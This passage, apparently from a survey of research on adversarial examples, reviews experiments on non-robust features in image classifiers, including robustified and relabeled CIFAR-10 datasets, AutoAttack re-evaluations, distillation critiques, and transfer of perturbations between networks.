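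Another possibility is that a search from noise finds some patterns that do not occur in photographs. The first classifier would respond to them because its training never taught it not to, and the new network would learn them because they predict the labels in its training set. They would not help the new network classify a photograph of a real frog. The accuracy figure is consistent with either explanation, or with both.

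A useful check would be to test the network on inversions of photographs that neither network had trained on. High accuracy there would mean that it had learned class information that holds across inversions and failed only on photographs. Ilyas and colleagues made this comparison for the robustified dataset. At ε = 0.25, the network's accuracy under attack was 77.33% on the inversions it had trained on, 62.49% on inversions of test photographs and 48.27% on the test photographs themselves. About half of the drop therefore came from switching to new inversions and half from switching to real photographs.

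The 45.60% figure is best read as a lower bound on what a network can learn about the classes from these noise-like inversions. The inversions therefore contain some information about the target's class, but the figure doesn't measure how much of the change made by the search is a real pattern and how much is something that only the classifier responds to.

### How much robustness the robustified dataset provides

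The robustified dataset was meant to show that fragility comes from the data. If the training images contain only robust features, standard training should produce a robust network without adversarial training. At ε = 0.5, the network trained on this dataset had 21.85% accuracy under attack, compared with 70.90% for the adversarially trained network and zero for standard training on the original photographs. Changing the images alone therefore appeared to make the network substantially more robust, though much less so than adversarial training did.

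Robustifying the images may remove some information. One reviewer, in the NeurIPS (2019) reviews published with the paper, noted that the robustified images looked more prototypical of their classes than the originals, and asked whether they were less diverse. A dataset with fewer unusual images would prepare a network less well for the unusual images in the test set.

A more serious problem is that the network may be less robust than it looks. Ilyas and colleagues attacked it with projected gradient descent (PGD), the same kind of search that adversarial training uses. This attack can fail even on a network that isn't robust, if the gradient is too small to guide the search. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. If p is 0.999999999, the loss and its gradient are both nearly zero, even if a small change to the image in the right direction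 would change the predicted class.

AutoAttack addresses this with four different attacks, including one that uses no gradients. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) compared AutoAttack's results with the published robustness figures for many defenses. AutoAttack gave a lower figure in all but one of 49 cases, and the difference was more than 10 percentage points in 13 of them.

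Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, applied AutoAttack to networks that they had trained on the robustified dataset. They made a version of their own and also used the one that Ilyas and colleagues had released. For the released version they report:

| Network | Accuracy | PGD, ε ≈ 0.5 | AutoAttack, ε ≈ 0.25 | AutoAttack, ε ≈ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
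| Three-layer convolutional network | 65.25% | 63.73% | 10.42% | 0.47% |
| AlexNet | 57.07% | 26.58% | 8.11% | 0.62% |
| VGG11 | 68.41% | 47.49% | 26.33% | 6.94% |
| ResNet20 | 72.36% | 35.71% | 7.21% | 0.19% |

The three-layer network seems almost immune to PGD, but it loses nearly all of its robustness under AutoAttack. The drop is much smaller with adversarial training. Under a different limit, which caps the change to each pixel value, an adversarially trained ResNet20 had 39.17% accuracy under PGD and 35.35% under AutoAttack.

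Tsilivis and colleagues trace the failure to overconfidence. Their networks labeled nearly every test image with extreme confidence, whether right or wrong, and the gradients vanished around the images they labeled correctly. When they ran the four parts of AutoAttack separately on the three-layer network, with a limit on the change to each pixel value, the part that used the ordinary loss left 60.02% accuracy, while each of the other three left less than 0.1%.

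These results do not transfer directly to the network that Ilyas and colleagues tested. They already tried an attack whose loss depends on the difference between class scores, and overconfidence should not flatten that loss in the same way. They also tried up to 2,500 steps of PGD, and no attack lowered the accuracy by more than two points. Tsilivis and colleagues trained without data augmentation (random flips and shifts of the training images) and selected the networks that did best against PGD. That selection could favor networks that only look robust.

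Augmentation seems to affect accuracy under attack. Li and colleagues report that a network trained on a robustified CIFAR-10 had 15.2% accuracy at ε = 0.5 under 1,000 steps of PGD and 3.4% under AutoAttack. In a comparison in their appendix, accuracy under AutoAttack with a limit on perturbation length was 8.24% without augmentation and 19.49% with flips and crops. If that limit was also 0.5, the higher figure is close to the 21.85% in the original paper. But the main experiments also used augmentation, so their results are hard to reconcile with those in the appendix.

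On this evidence, the robustified dataset provides some real robustness under favorable training, but far less than adversarial training does, and PGD can greatly overstate that robustness. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features in the data are not the only source of fragility. Another possible explanation is that the search that produced the robustified images brought back non-robust patterns along with the visible ones. Either way, the claim that removing non-robust features from the data is enough for robustness is weaker than it looked in 2019. The 87.68% and 45.60% accuracies are unaffected, because they were measured on ordinary photographs with no attack.

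### Networks that learn without labels

Li and colleagues also tested whether non-robust features meet their stricter standard of usefulness, which requires a feature to work under several kinds of training. They trained networks without labels on the original, robustified and non-robust images, using three methods. Contrastive learning teaches a network to give similar representations to two altered copies of an image and dissimilar ones to different images. Masked image modeling trains it to fill in hidden parts of an image, and a diffusion model learns to remove added noise.

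After this training, they fitted a linear classifier to each network's representation, using the labels of the same dataset, and tested it on real photographs. Their measure of relative usefulness is

relative usefulness = accuracy after training on the altered images / accuracy after training on the original images

They computed this ratio for the three methods and for supervised learning (ordinary training with labels), and took the lowest of the four ratios as the overall score. Their second dataset, Tiny-ImageNet, has 200 classes. The table also gives their scores for supervised learning alone.

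| Dataset | Features | Lowest relative usefulness | Supervised learning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | robust | 0.791 | 0.854 |
| CIFAR-10 | non-robust | 0.307 | 0.823 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | robust | 0.672 | 0.407 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | non-robust | 0.134 | 0.396 |

Robust and non-robust features are almost equally useful with labels, but without labels the non-robust features lose most of their usefulness while the robust ones keep much of theirs. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (2024) offers similar evidence from networks that learn from examples of a single class.

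Some class information probably survived even in the inversions with the lowest scores. On CIFAR-10, guessing gives 10% accuracy, so a ratio of 0.307 would match guessing only if the original images had given about 33%. On Tiny-ImageNet, guessing gives 0.5%, so the original images would have had to give less than 4%. The original images are unlikely to have given accuracies this low on either dataset.

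A defender of the hypothesis can also reply that the patterns only have to predict labels, not help a network fill in hidden pixels. The supervised scores show that the images contain class information, because a network can learn it from them. The other scores measure whether a network picks up that information when it is trained without labels.

A self-supervised network has little reason to represent such small changes. When a change has length 0.5 in a CIFAR-10 image, a network that fills in missing parts can improve its average squared error by at most about 0.00008 by getting the change right. Getting the visible truck or ship right matters far more. Contrastive learning rewards a network for ignoring whatever its random crops and color changes disturb, which may well include faint, fine-grained patterns. The linear classifier then has to find the label in a representation that mostly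 describes the starting photograph, which is unrelated to the label.

Li and colleagues could point out that the robust features also came from a supervised network, yet they work with the other methods. The origin of the patterns therefore cannot be the whole explanation. But the robustified images visibly show their subjects, so a network that learns to represent what is visible will represent the right thing. The comparison shows that visible features are easier to learn without labels, but invisible ones could still be just as predictive.

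A further experiment in their appendix is harder to answer. They reversed the roles by extracting images from a contrastive network, starting from noise, and training other networks on them. The images looked random, but the contrastive network represented them much like the original photographs. A new contrastive network trained on these images reached 60.02% on CIFAR-10, while a supervised network reached only 18.71%. This time the supervised network had the labels throughout training, so its training favored any pattern that predicted them.

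The 60.02% result supports the hypothesis in one respect, because it shows that static extracted from a network that never trained on labels can contain a good deal of class information. But the 18.71% result suggests that a pattern's usefulness depends on how the network learns, as well as on the pattern and the label, which are all that the formal definition considers. The supervised network may have learned some other regularity in the static that does not occur in photographs. That would again be the distribution shift, in a form that affects one kind of training more than another.

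Calling the patterns shortcuts does not refute the hypothesis either, because a shortcut must still predict the label. The term implies only that the patterns have little to do with what people mean by a frog, which the hypothesis already accepts. For inversions of ordinary classifiers, step 1 needs only patterns that are predictive for networks trained with labels, and the non-robust dataset is good evidence that such patterns exist. The broader idea that they are as real as fur or claws for any learner is poorly supported.

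A pattern can also predict the class on average but mislead on particular images. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a standard and a robust ResNet-50 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. The standard network alone was right on 5,002, and the robust network alone was right on 2,140. Filtering out fine detail from those 2,140 photographs raised the standard network's accuracy on them from zero to 31.8%. The researchers take this as evidence that non-robust patterns had pointed to the wrong class.

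Some of that recovery would happen anyway. Zhang and colleagues chose photographs that the standard network had misclassified, so no alteration could lower its accuracy on them. They also found that cropping 2% from the edges fixed about a third of these errors but caused nearly as many new ones on other photographs, as one would expect if the network had been nearly undecided about many of them.

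Their transplant experiment is more informative about inversions. They took the fine detail from a photograph that the standard network had misclassified and put it into one that both networks had labeled correctly. The wrong label transferred in only 0.17% of pairs, but it returned 99.9% of the time when they put the detail back into its own photograph. In the 1,024-pixel example, the search added the same pattern to every starting image, but the effect of fine detail in real photographs evidently depends on the rest of the photograph. An inversion succeeds on an unrelated photograph because the search fits the change to that photograph.

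## Learning from imperceptible changes alone

Traces of the target's visible shape may have helped the networks that learned from inversions. Ilyas and colleagues also ran an experiment in which every change is too small to see. They checked whether a new network could learn from such changes to recognize real photographs. This tests step 2 of the argument, that standard classifiers use predictive patterns invisible to people.

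### Two ways to relabel the photographs

The procedure builds a training set of perturbed photographs:

1. Train a standard classifier on the original photographs and leave it fixed.
2. For each training photograph x, which belongs to class y, choose a target class t.
3. Search near x for an image x′ that the classifier assigns to t, by minimizing the loss L(x′, t) subject to ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ε.
4. Save x′ with the label t.
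5. Train a new network on the saved images in the standard way, and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

The limit ε was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet, and each search took 100 steps of length 0.1. The steps were chosen only to make the classifier more confident in the target class, whereas an inversion is meant to match a target photograph.

Ilyas and colleagues made two versions of the dataset. For the random version, they drew t at random from all the classes, so about one CIFAR-10 image in ten kept its correct label by chance. For the fixed version, t was always the next class in the list, or the first class if the image belonged to the last. Every frog, for example, got the label "horse".

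In the random version, an image's visible content is almost unrelated to its label. In the fixed version, it predicts the label perfectly, but by a rule that is wrong for real photographs. A network could fit every training label by learning rules such as labeling frogs as horses, and it would then get nearly every real photograph wrong. The fixed version is therefore the stricter test, because to do well on real photographs a network has to learn the faint perturbations even though the visible content is an easy way to fit the training labels.

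| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random version | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed version | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing gives 10% on CIFAR-10, so the new network learned a good deal about real photographs from both versions. To check that they had not tuned their networks to one test set, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10.1, a set of photographs collected separately by other researchers. Accuracy there was 55% for the random version and 44% for the fixed one.

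The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because the classes differ in size. The "dog" class combines 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes in the collection. If the test photographs keep those proportions, a network that always answered "dog" would score about 58%. Neither relabeled dataset favors that answer, since the random labels cover the nine classes evenly and the fixed rule gives the dog photographs a different label. Even so, the 64.4% score could come largely from dog photographs, so the CIFAR-10 figures are better evidence.

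In an appendix to the paper, Ilyas and colleagues compared the two rules that a network could learn from the fixed version. They scored the trained network's answers on real CIFAR-10 photographs twice, first against the correct label and then against the next label in the list. They did the same for a network trained on a fixed version whose perturbations came from a robust classifier.

| Source of the perturbations | Answers with the correct label | Answers with the next label |
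|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Robust classifier | 5.8% | 65.5% |

When the perturbations came from a standard classifier, the network relied mostly on the invisible patterns, although the visible rule also had some effect. The network gave the next label in 16.2% of its answers and each of the eight other wrong labels in about 5%.

The robust classifier serves as a control. A perturbation of length 0.5 usually does not change its answer, so the search adds little that could connect an image with its new label. As expected, the new network learned the visible rule. Perturbing and relabeling images therefore produces good accuracy on real photographs only if the perturbations come from a classifier that is sensitive to predictive patterns.

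### Faint traces of visible features

A small perturbation cannot turn a frog into a horse, but it can make the frog look very slightly more like one. In the random version, a network may be able to learn from that slight resemblance. Engstrom and colleagues explain how, using the example of a single visible feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. An adversary can shift this feature by only 0.1, so it is robust.

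Let the labels also be 1 for cat and −1 for dog. In the random version, half the images get a label that matches their content, and the perturbation strengthens their feature to 1.1 or −1.1. The other half get the wrong label, and the perturbation weakens their feature to 0.9 or −0.9. The average product of feature and label is (1.1 − 0.9)/2 = 0.1. This correlation is weak but easy to detect with tens of thousands of images. A classifier that used only this feature would label every unaltered photograph correctly.

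In the fixed version, every image has the wrong label. The average product is −0.9, and a classifier that used only this feature would get every unaltered photograph wrong.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured how much this matters. He took ten linear features, one per class, from a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10. Because the features are linear, he could calculate exactly how they respond to an attack. At least 80% of the test photographs kept their predicted class under any change of length up to 0.25. He then trained a linear classifier on each relabeled dataset using only these features. Accuracy on real photographs was 23.5% after training on the random version and 6.81% after training on the fixed version.

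Goh describes the 23.5% as part of a total of 88%. That total matches the Restricted ImageNet result of 87.9%, but he used CIFAR-10, where the random version gave 63.3%. The leakage is more serious when measured against the CIFAR-10 total. His ten features then achieve about 25% of the network's accuracy above guessing, compared with 17% if the total were 88%.

He calls this a weak lower bound, because a deep network could pick up visible traces that ten linear features miss. When Ilyas and colleagues made the random version with a robust classifier, whose perturbations should consist mostly of robust features, a new network finished training at 25.2% accuracy, down from a higher value earlier in training. Some of the 63.3% is therefore probably due to visible features, but nobody has measured how much.

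The fixed version does not have this problem. Goh's features scored below the 10% expected from guessing, as they should if they mostly point to the wrong class. A more complex network could in principle learn that a faint trace of a horse means "horse". But it would also have learned that a complete horse means "ship", so the trace would help little in classifying a real photograph of a horse.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that they designed the fixed version partly to rule out leakage. Goh agrees that this version provides stronger evidence, and he finds it plausible that non-robust features produce most of its accuracy. The 43.7% is therefore a better estimate than the 63.3% of what a network can learn from the invisible patterns alone. It may be too low, because the visible content pushed the network toward wrong answers.

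### Learning from wrong labels without perturbations

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Eric Wallace (2019) questioned whether the perturbations were needed. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the training set, which gave it 63.1% accuracy on the test set. He then had it label all 50,000 training photographs and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, with its wrong labels. A new ResNet-18 trained only on these unaltered, mislabeled photographs reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set.

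This is possible because a trained network's mistakes are systematic. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs and so labels a horse on grass as a frog. A new network trained on this mistake learns the same association, which helps it classify real photographs more accurately than guessing would.

Wallace also tried pictures from an unrelated task. He trained a network to read the handwritten digits of MNIST, with 99.1% accuracy, and had it label the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST, so a dress could be labeled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures and these labels then read MNIST digits with 91.04% accuracy, or 94.5% when he first adjusted the clothing pictures to have the same mean and variance as the digits.

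He concludes that all of these results, including those of Ilyas and colleagues, are indirect forms of distillation. The labels come from a trained network, so they contain information about that network, and a second network can partly recover it.

Engstrom and colleagues accept much of this. The second network's design may differ from the first's, so it cannot be copying weights, but it can copy the features the first network uses. They say this is exactly their hypothesis. If those features did not predict the class of real photographs, a network that copied them would do badly on real photographs.

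One of Wallace's examples appears to work without any predictive features. He placed 32 points at random in a square, gave each a random label and trained a small network until it labeled all of them correctly. He then perturbed the points so that the network mislabeled them, and trained a second network on the perturbed points with those wrong labels. The second network labeled 23 of the 32 original points correctly, where guessing would give about 16. The labels were random, so the second network can only have recovered something that the first had memorized.

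But the first network had trained on these same 32 points. On new points with random labels, both networks would be right half the time. The signs t_i in the 1,024-pixel example behave the same way. Ilyas and colleagues tested their networks on photographs that neither network had trained on, where copying memorized accidental patterns does not help.

Wallace's interpretation could also mean that enough labeled images determine a classifier completely, whatever features it uses. Engstrom and colleagues reply that this is true of linear classifiers but not of deep networks, which can fit far more label patterns than the training set could determine. They add that other researchers failed to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its outputs on random noise. Nakkiran also built a dataset using specially made perturbations that caused the first network to misclassify images, but a new network trained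 on this dataset learned almost nothing.

The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to, because distillation describes how information passes from one network to the next, while the hypothesis concerns what that information is. Wallace's results show that learning from wrong labels is not, by itself, evidence of invisible patterns, because his photographs were unaltered and whatever caused the mistakes could be as visible as a green background. In Ilyas and colleagues' experiment, the evidence that the patterns are invisible comes from the limit on the perturbation and the fixed rule.

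### Why a network can learn from perturbations

For simple networks, it is possible to calculate what a perturbation contains. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, analyze a network with one hidden layer and two classes, labeled 1 and −1. They assume that the N training images are nearly orthogonal, which means that any two of them have an inner product close to zero. After long training, such a network classifies an image z by the sign of

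F(z) = Σ λ_n · y_n · ⟨x_n, z⟩

where x_n and y_n are the training images and their labels, λ_n are positive weights, and ⟨x_n, z⟩ is the inner product, which measures how similar z is to x_n. In effect, the network compares z with every training image and takes a weighted vote.

The score F rises fastest in the direction S = Σ λ_n · y_n · x_n, which is the same for every z. To move an image toward the target class t_n within the limit ε, the best perturbation is therefore

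δ_n = ε · t_n · S / ‖S‖

This change is a faint blend of all the training images, with those of one class added and those of the other subtracted. A viewer would probably see nothing in it, but it contains information from the whole training set.

Now suppose that a second network trains on the perturbed images with the labels t_n. Each image contributes t_n · ⟨x_n + δ_n, z⟩ to its vote. Since t_n · t_n = 1, the label cancels out of the part that comes from the perturbation, and the second network's score is

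G(z) = weighted average of t_n · ⟨x_n, z⟩ + ε · F(z) / ‖S‖

The average reflects the visible photographs with their new labels. The rest is the first network's score multiplied by a positive constant. With random labels, the photographs' contributions largely cancel, while the perturbations' contributions add up. For a typical test image, which is weakly similar to many training images, the ratio of the perturbations' share to the photographs' share grows in proportion to √N. With enough training images, the two networks therefore give the same answers, except on test images that closely resemble a few training images and have little similarity to the rest.

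When labels are assigned by a fixed rule, the photographs' contributions need not cancel. Kumano and colleagues find that these contributions and those of the imperceptible changes then grow at the same rate, so neither is certain to outweigh the other. This fits the lower accuracy that Ilyas and colleagues found with fixed-rule labels.

The proof requires perturbations about √N times smaller than those in real experiments, which is 224 times smaller for 50,000 images. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) removes this restriction and allows any data, including images that are not nearly orthogonal. It instead requires a hidden layer so wide that its weights barely change during training. The required width grows with the square of the number of pixel values, and for CIFAR-10 that square is about nine million. In tests on simple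 artificial data, though, about 100 hidden units were enough.

In this setting, a perturbation is again a weighted sum of training images, plus a remainder that matters less as images get larger. Training images similar to the one being perturbed get more weight. The two networks agree on a test image if an approximate formula for the first network's score and a similar formula for the second's both give values that are far enough from zero and have the same sign.

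The last condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, but it does hold in the important case where the test image consistently resembles one class more than the other. More pixels always make the conditions easier to meet, while larger perturbations, more images and longer training help only up to a point. The analysis covers only shallow networks, in which a perturbation contains the training images but none of the more abstract features that a deep network builds from them.

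Both proofs concern agreement between the two networks, not accuracy on new photographs. An artificial experiment in the earlier paper illustrates the difference. Kumano and colleagues trained the first network on images of random noise with random labels, so there was nothing real to learn. They then perturbed fresh noise images to fool this network and trained a second network on them. With 10,000 pixel values and 10,000 perturbed images, the second network gave 99% of the original noise images their random labels.

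The "class features" that Kumano and colleagues describe in perturbations therefore include accidental patterns that the first network memorized. The theory explains why copying works, and in that respect it supports Wallace. Whether the copied patterns predict anything depends on the data, and only a test on new photographs can show whether they do.

The earlier paper also repeats the experiment on real images, with perturbations of limited length. Besides the random and fixed versions, Kumano and colleagues made one by adding the perturbations to uniform random noise instead of to the original images.

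| Dataset | Original images, random target | Original images, fixed target | Random noise, random target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.9% | 38.4% | 27.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 54.8% | 25.1% | 30.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 10.2% |

The CIFAR-10 result for fixed targets is very close to the original 43.7%. The noise results are more relevant to inversions that look like static. A network could learn something about digits and clothing from perturbed noise alone, but its 10.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 was no better than guessing. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise and photographs may differ too much for a network to carry over what it learns.

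By contrast, a network trained on inversions that started from noise reached 45.60% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The gap could arise because an inversion matches the whole representation of a real photograph and can change the starting image by any amount, while these perturbations were small and aimed only at a class. Noise perturbed toward "frog" may therefore hold much less usable information than noise turned into an inversion of a particular frog photograph.

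*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) offers a rival explanation that doesn't rely on predictive patterns. It proposes that natural images lie on a thin sheet within the space of all possible images, and that a classifier's boundary runs along this sheet with shallow dimples. The boundary passes a distance ε below the sheet where the images show cats and ε above it where they show guacamole. An adversarial perturbation moves a cat image straight down through the boundary, in an off-manifold direction, which leads away from natural-looking images.

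Suppose the perturbed cats are 2ε below the sheet and labeled "guacamole", and the perturbed guacamoles are 2ε above it and labeled "cat". A new network's boundary again lies ε from its training images, so it passes ε below the sheet at the cats and ε above it at the guacamoles. The first network's boundary ran in the same place, so the new network labels the original photographs correctly.

This account works well for two classes with swapped labels, but it is harder to see how it would explain the random version or the datasets made of inversions. In those cases, the images in the frogs' part of the sheet would have moved toward all ten classes equally often, so nothing would indicate that the original photographs in that part were frogs.

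### Medical images

Mouton and colleagues repeated the random version with medical images in 2026. They used five tasks from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images that includes tissue samples, X-rays and ultrasound scans. They took images that a standard network classified correctly, changed each pixel value by at most four steps on the 256-step scale, and relabeled each image with its target class. They then trained a new network of the same design on these images.

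The new network did much better than guessing on all five tasks. Its accuracy, averaged over classes, was 59.24% on the tissue images of PathMNIST, compared with 11% for guessing, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, compared with 50% for guessing. An attack of the same size reduced its accuracy to almost zero, as with ordinary networks.

Since Mouton and colleagues did not make a fixed version, visible features may have leaked into these results as Goh described. PneumoniaMNIST, which has only two classes, might be an exception. If the target always differed from the true class, every image would be labeled as the other class, as in a fixed version. But Mouton and colleagues describe the visible features as uncorrelated with the new labels, which would require about half of the labels to be correct. The results extend the finding to other kinds of images but are weaker evidence than the 43.7% on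 CIFAR-10.

In the study, adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2 to 12 percentage points compared with standard training. On OctMNIST, a collection of retinal scans, accuracy fell from 82.90% to 72.60%.

The accuracy that robust networks lose on unaltered images gives a rough idea of how much the standard networks gained from fragile patterns. The comparison is rough because adversarial training also makes the task harder in other ways, so a robust network may do worse both because it ignores invisible features and because it has failed to learn some visible ones.

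### What ordinary classifiers use on unaltered photographs

The relabeled datasets show that a network can learn from the invisible patterns and that a standard classifier responds to them, but not how much a standard classifier depends on them when it labels an unaltered photograph. The new networks trained on images whose visible content was useless or misleading, but in ordinary training the visible and invisible patterns agree, so a network could depend on either or both.

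The perturbed images probably also exaggerate the patterns. On CIFAR-10, an attack of half the length allowed here already makes a standard classifier mislabel nearly every photograph. The search therefore usually kept raising the target's score after the classifier's answer had changed. The network trained on the fixed version favored invisible patterns over visible ones, but it had learned from unusually strong examples of the invisible ones. Still, the patterns must be strong enough in real photographs for the network to recognize them there.

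This gap matters less for inversions than for claims about how classifiers work in general. An inversion search changes whatever moves the representation most for a given change in the pixels. It could therefore favor invisible patterns, which take only small pixel changes to alter, even if they played only a small part in classifying real photographs.

In another comment on the original paper, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer showed that networks can learn to classify unperturbed photographs from their high-frequency part alone, meaning the finest detail. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed this as support. But the result again shows only what a network can learn when it has no other information.

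The comparison of a standard and a robust ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to measuring use. Their counts depend on the size of the attack that the robust network had trained against:

| Robust network's training limit | Both correct | Only standard correct | Only robust correct | Neither correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | 34,270 | 3,803 | 2,317 | 9,610 |
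| ε = 1 | 33,071 | 5,002 | 2,140 | 9,787 |
| ε = 3 | 29,610 | 8,463 | 1,807 | 10,120 |

The standard network is the same in every row and classifies 38,073 photographs correctly. The robust network gets 10% of these wrong at ε = 0.5, 13% at ε = 1 and 22% at ε = 3. These are the photographs that the standard network is most likely to have needed invisible patterns to classify correctly. Their share more than doubles depending on which robust network is used, so it isn't a fixed measure of how much the standard network depends on such patterns. For the photographs that both networks get right, visible features could have been enough, but the standard network may not have used them.

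Zhang and colleagues removed fine detail from the photographs to see what the standard network relied on. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 23.7% on the 5,002 photographs that only it had labeled correctly at ε = 1, but only to 85.1% on those that both networks had labeled correctly. They conclude that its predictions on the 5,002 photographs rely entirely on fine-grained shortcuts.

That claim is too strong. The 23.7% is not directly comparable with the 85.1% because it comes from a more severe filter, with a cutoff at 30 on the frequency scale instead of 50. The 5,002 photographs are ones that a robust network misclassifies, so they are probably harder on average, and almost any damage would reduce accuracy more on them. The filter also removes visible detail, such as fur texture, along with anything invisible.

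The result still makes it likely that standard networks use fine detail when classifying unaltered photographs, including some of the kind that robust networks ignore. The standard network gave its answers on the 5,002 photographs an average probability of 0.66, so most of its correct answers there were probably not lucky guesses between classes it rated almost equally likely.

The photographs that only the robust network got right made up between 3% and 5% of the total for every pair of networks that Zhang and colleagues tried, including vision transformers, whose design is quite different from that of ResNets. Fragile patterns may have misled the standard network on these photographs, but the photographs differed from one design to another. The number that two designs' sets had in common, divided by the number in at least one of them, was typically below 0.15. Two unrelated sets of this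 size would score about 0.02, so the overlap may be more than chance, but most of the photographs that mislead one design do not mislead another.

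## Whether the noise is shared between models or peculiar to one

If the static in an inversion consists of patterns that help classify photographs, other networks trained on similar photographs should have learned many of those patterns too. An invisible change that makes one network classify a photograph of a beagle as a crab should then push other networks toward "crab" as well. If the change exploits a peculiarity of that network's weights, it should barely affect the others.

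A perturbation computed for one network transfers if it also fools another, but transfer alone does not prove that a pattern is useful. In the 1,024-pixel example, two classifiers trained on the same 64 images of pure noise would learn the same chance signs t_i. A perturbation made for one would fool the other, even though the signs are useless for classifying new images. Good evidence that a pattern is useful therefore combines transfer with a test on new photographs.

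### Two worlds

Engstrom and colleagues describe two possible worlds. In World 1, adversarial perturbations exploit bugs. A classifier might, for example, give a large weight to an image property that does not help with new photographs, so that making the property slightly positive or negative would decide the answer. In World 2, perturbations change features that are useful for classifying ordinary photographs. World 1 would be better news, since improved training might remove the bugs. But networks trained on the relabeled datasets worked on real photographs, which they would not have done if bugs were the whole explanation.

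Ilyas and colleagues used the fixed version of the relabeled dataset, whose perturbations came from a standard ResNet-50, to connect this result with transfer. They trained networks of five designs on the dataset and measured their accuracy on real photographs. They also measured how often the ResNet-50's perturbations fooled standard classifiers of each design. The designs that learned the most from the perturbations were also fooled by them most often.

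At Nakkiran's suggestion, they repeated the comparison with a stricter count, in which a perturbation succeeded only if the other network predicted the exact class the perturbation was designed to produce, and the relationship held. This helps to rule out general fragility as the explanation, because a design that is merely fragile would make more mistakes of every kind, not the intended one in particular. Five designs are still very few for a correlation.

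### Perturbations that fool only one network

Nakkiran argued that some adversarial examples use useful features and others do not. An ordinary search for an adversarial example picks up useful features along with anything else that changes the classifier's output. Planes usually appear against a blue sky, so a search that gets a dog classified as a plane may make the picture slightly bluer. He modeled the gradient as the sum of a part that adds features of the target class and a random part that points off the manifold. He then tried to follow only the random part.

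To do this, he trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the network to fool, f, and ten more, f₁ to f₁₀, from different random starting weights. For an image x of class y and a target class t, his search solves

minimize over x′: L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(f_i, x′, y), with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The first term pushes f toward the wrong class, and the second keeps the other ten networks on the right one. A pattern that all eleven networks use would lower the first term but raise the second, so the search has to find a pattern that only f responds to.

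Nakkiran tested the perturbed images on a newly trained ResNet-18 that had not been used in the search. He also repeated the relabeling experiment, giving each perturbed image the next label in the list and training a new network on the relabeled images.

| Perturbation | Success against f | Transfer to a new network | Correct labels after relabeling | Next labels after relabeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
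| Ordinary, length up to 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, length up to 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Ordinary, up to 8 steps per pixel value | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, up to 8 steps per pixel value | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

His perturbations fooled f almost every time, but they hardly transferred, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. With the limit of 2.5, the new network gave the correct label to 2.8% of real photographs and each of the eight remaining wrong labels to about 3.3%, so the correct label was no more likely than an arbitrary wrong one.

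The low accuracy could come from misleading patterns as well as from a lack of useful ones. The second term rewards any change that raises the ten other networks' confidence in the original class, so the search may strengthen a frog's own invisible patterns. In the relabeled dataset those patterns are labeled "horse", and a network that learned them would misclassify real frogs.

Crawford and colleagues checked this by also building Nakkiran's perturbations into the random version of the dataset, where the original class is unrelated to the new label and so cannot mislead the network in this way. Accuracy on real photographs was 11.3%, close to guessing, compared with 62.0% for ordinary perturbations. In the fixed version, the figures were 7.8% and 33.4%. Nakkiran's perturbations do seem to contain almost nothing of the target class.

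Nakkiran also allowed larger perturbations, with a length of up to 2.5, five times the 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues had used in the original experiment on CIFAR-10. Spread evenly over the image, a perturbation of length 2.5 changes each pixel value by about 4.5% of the brightness range, compared with 0.9% for one of length 0.5. A search that must leave ten other networks unaffected may need these larger perturbations, in which case such bugs might play little part in smaller ones. Nakkiran says a variant that subtracts the other networks' average gradient toward the target class works well for small ε, but he gives no figures for it.

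Engstrom and colleagues concede that such bugs exist, but reply that useful non-robust features also exist, so fixing the bugs would not make classifiers robust. They also see Nakkiran's result as support for the link between transfer and learning, since perturbations that did not transfer also failed to teach a new network. When they added his dataset to their plot of the five designs, it fell on the same trend line. Ilyas and colleagues added a footnote to their paper that cites his counterexample.

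They also argue that ordinary perturbations contain more than a slight leakage of useful features, because a network trained on their fixed version followed the invisible patterns more often than the visible rule. The same was narrowly true with Nakkiran's ordinary perturbations of length 2.5. But with his limit on each pixel value, the network followed the visible rule more often, by 40.4% to 23.7%. How strongly the invisible patterns influence the network evidently depends on how the search for perturbations is set up.

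The static in an ordinary inversion is probably a mixture of useful patterns and quirks of the particular network, but the exchange leaves open how much of each it contains. An inversion search has no second term to keep other networks' outputs unchanged, so it should pick up useful patterns, and nothing stops it from picking up quirks too.

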